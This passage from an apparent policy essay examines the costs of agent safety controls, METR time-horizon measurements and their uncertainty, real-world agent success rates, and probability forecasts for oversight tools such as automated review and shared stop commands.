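A large company can be its own platform. Suppose a bank runs 60 agent applications and faces the costs in the earlier example. Separate controls for each application would cost 60 × 50 = 3,000 units. One internal control shared by all of them would cost 2,000 + (60 × 5) = 2,300 units. The outside platform's badly fitting version would cost 60 × 55 = 3,300 units, including the bank's share of the fixed cost.

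The bank would therefore build its own control, and the platform would have to spread its fixed cost over 140 products instead of 200, raising each product's share from 10 units to about 14. Small companies could end up paying more for a control that large ones initially helped to finance.

However, controls need maintenance, and a platform can learn from attacks on all its customers. Nuro's engineer dropped his own reviewer as soon as Anthropic offered a similar one. Large deployers seem more likely to buy the basic mechanism and build the parts that contain their own rules. Banks, hospitals and government departments have the strongest reasons to build more themselves, since a general control may fit them badly and a failure could do serious harm.

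### How fast are agents improving?

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of how long a task an agent can complete. An agent's "50% time horizon" is the time a human expert takes to do tasks that METR predicts the agent will complete half the time. To estimate it, METR has people and agents attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve that relates each agent's success to the human time. An agent with a ten-hour horizon may finish a task in much less time than the ten hours an expert would take.

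Longer tasks would make approval prompts harder to rely on. If an agent needed approval once for every ten minutes the work would take a person, a two-hour task would produce 12 prompts and a 16-hour task would produce 96. Anthropic's testers had nearly stopped catching dangerous commands after about 50 prompts.

#### What METR can measure

The newest time-horizon results are imprecise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR researcher Cotra (2026) gives an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test suite had few very long tasks, and METR had often estimated how long those tasks take humans instead of measuring it. In January, Cotra had predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March, she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

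In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR also explains on the tracker that an average can hide very uneven performance. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A deployer therefore needs to know how an agent performs on the deployer's own kind of task before relaxing oversight.

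Even the trend depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) expanded its suite in January, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and its estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over the roughly 400 days to the end of 2027, the horizon would grow about fivefold with a 165-day doubling time and about eightfold with a 131-day one. Over the 1,500 days to the end of 2030, it would grow by factors of about 550 and 2,800, respectively. These projections are too far apart to be a sound basis for dividing responsibility.

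Equal percentage increases in time horizon may not be equal gains in capability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

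On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, progress remained exponential on some tasks, but models were weaker where success required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

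These results suggest that a model can get much better at long, checkable tasks without improving as quickly at deciding what is worth doing, though they don't test whether an agent can book the right hotel.

#### What happens in real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeeded at tasks in its own research. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that serves models to users.

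In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam, a writer sceptical of forecasts of very rapid progress, calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. These are 33 and 41 times shorter than estimates based on METR's benchmark. Part of the gap arises because METR's human testers are new to the task, while a company's own experts may finish the same work much faster. Naam accepts this but argues that it can't explain the whole gap. His OpenAI figure also includes his own adjustment for vague tasks and faulty tools.

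The real-work figures are more useful than the benchmark for thinking about safety duties, because deployers supervise agents in messy settings. In those figures, agents are improving rapidly but still fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

Progress could still speed up. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that the company's models had improved on its capability index about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI by October 2026. But outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

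#### How faster progress would change the forecasts

If success on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks kept rising by 22 percentage points every seven months, it would reach 79% by the end of 2027. Suppose instead that it passes 90%. The author gives this a probability of 20%, and in that case would change the forecasts as follows:

| Forecast | Current probability | If success passes 90% by the end of 2027 |
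|---|---|---|
| Automated review is on by default in Codex by the end of 2027 | 70% | 85% |
| A large card issuer offers a running total for several companies' agents by the end of 2027 | 50% | 60% |
| One command can stop agents on two companies' platforms by the end of 2030 | 40% | 55% |
| Business customers remain responsible for judging whether an agent suits a task, to the end of 2030 | 85% | 75% |

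The first three probabilities rise because more capable agents would take more actions between human checks. A person who checks an agent's work once a day has more need of automatic limits if the agent can do a week's work in a morning.

The last probability falls because suppliers might become confident enough to sell a guaranteed result for some narrow tasks, such as filing a standard expense claim. It falls only a little because a capable agent can still pursue the wrong aim, and can do more before anyone notices. For example, the traveller's agent might mistakenly book the room, a restaurant and a car in Massachusetts.
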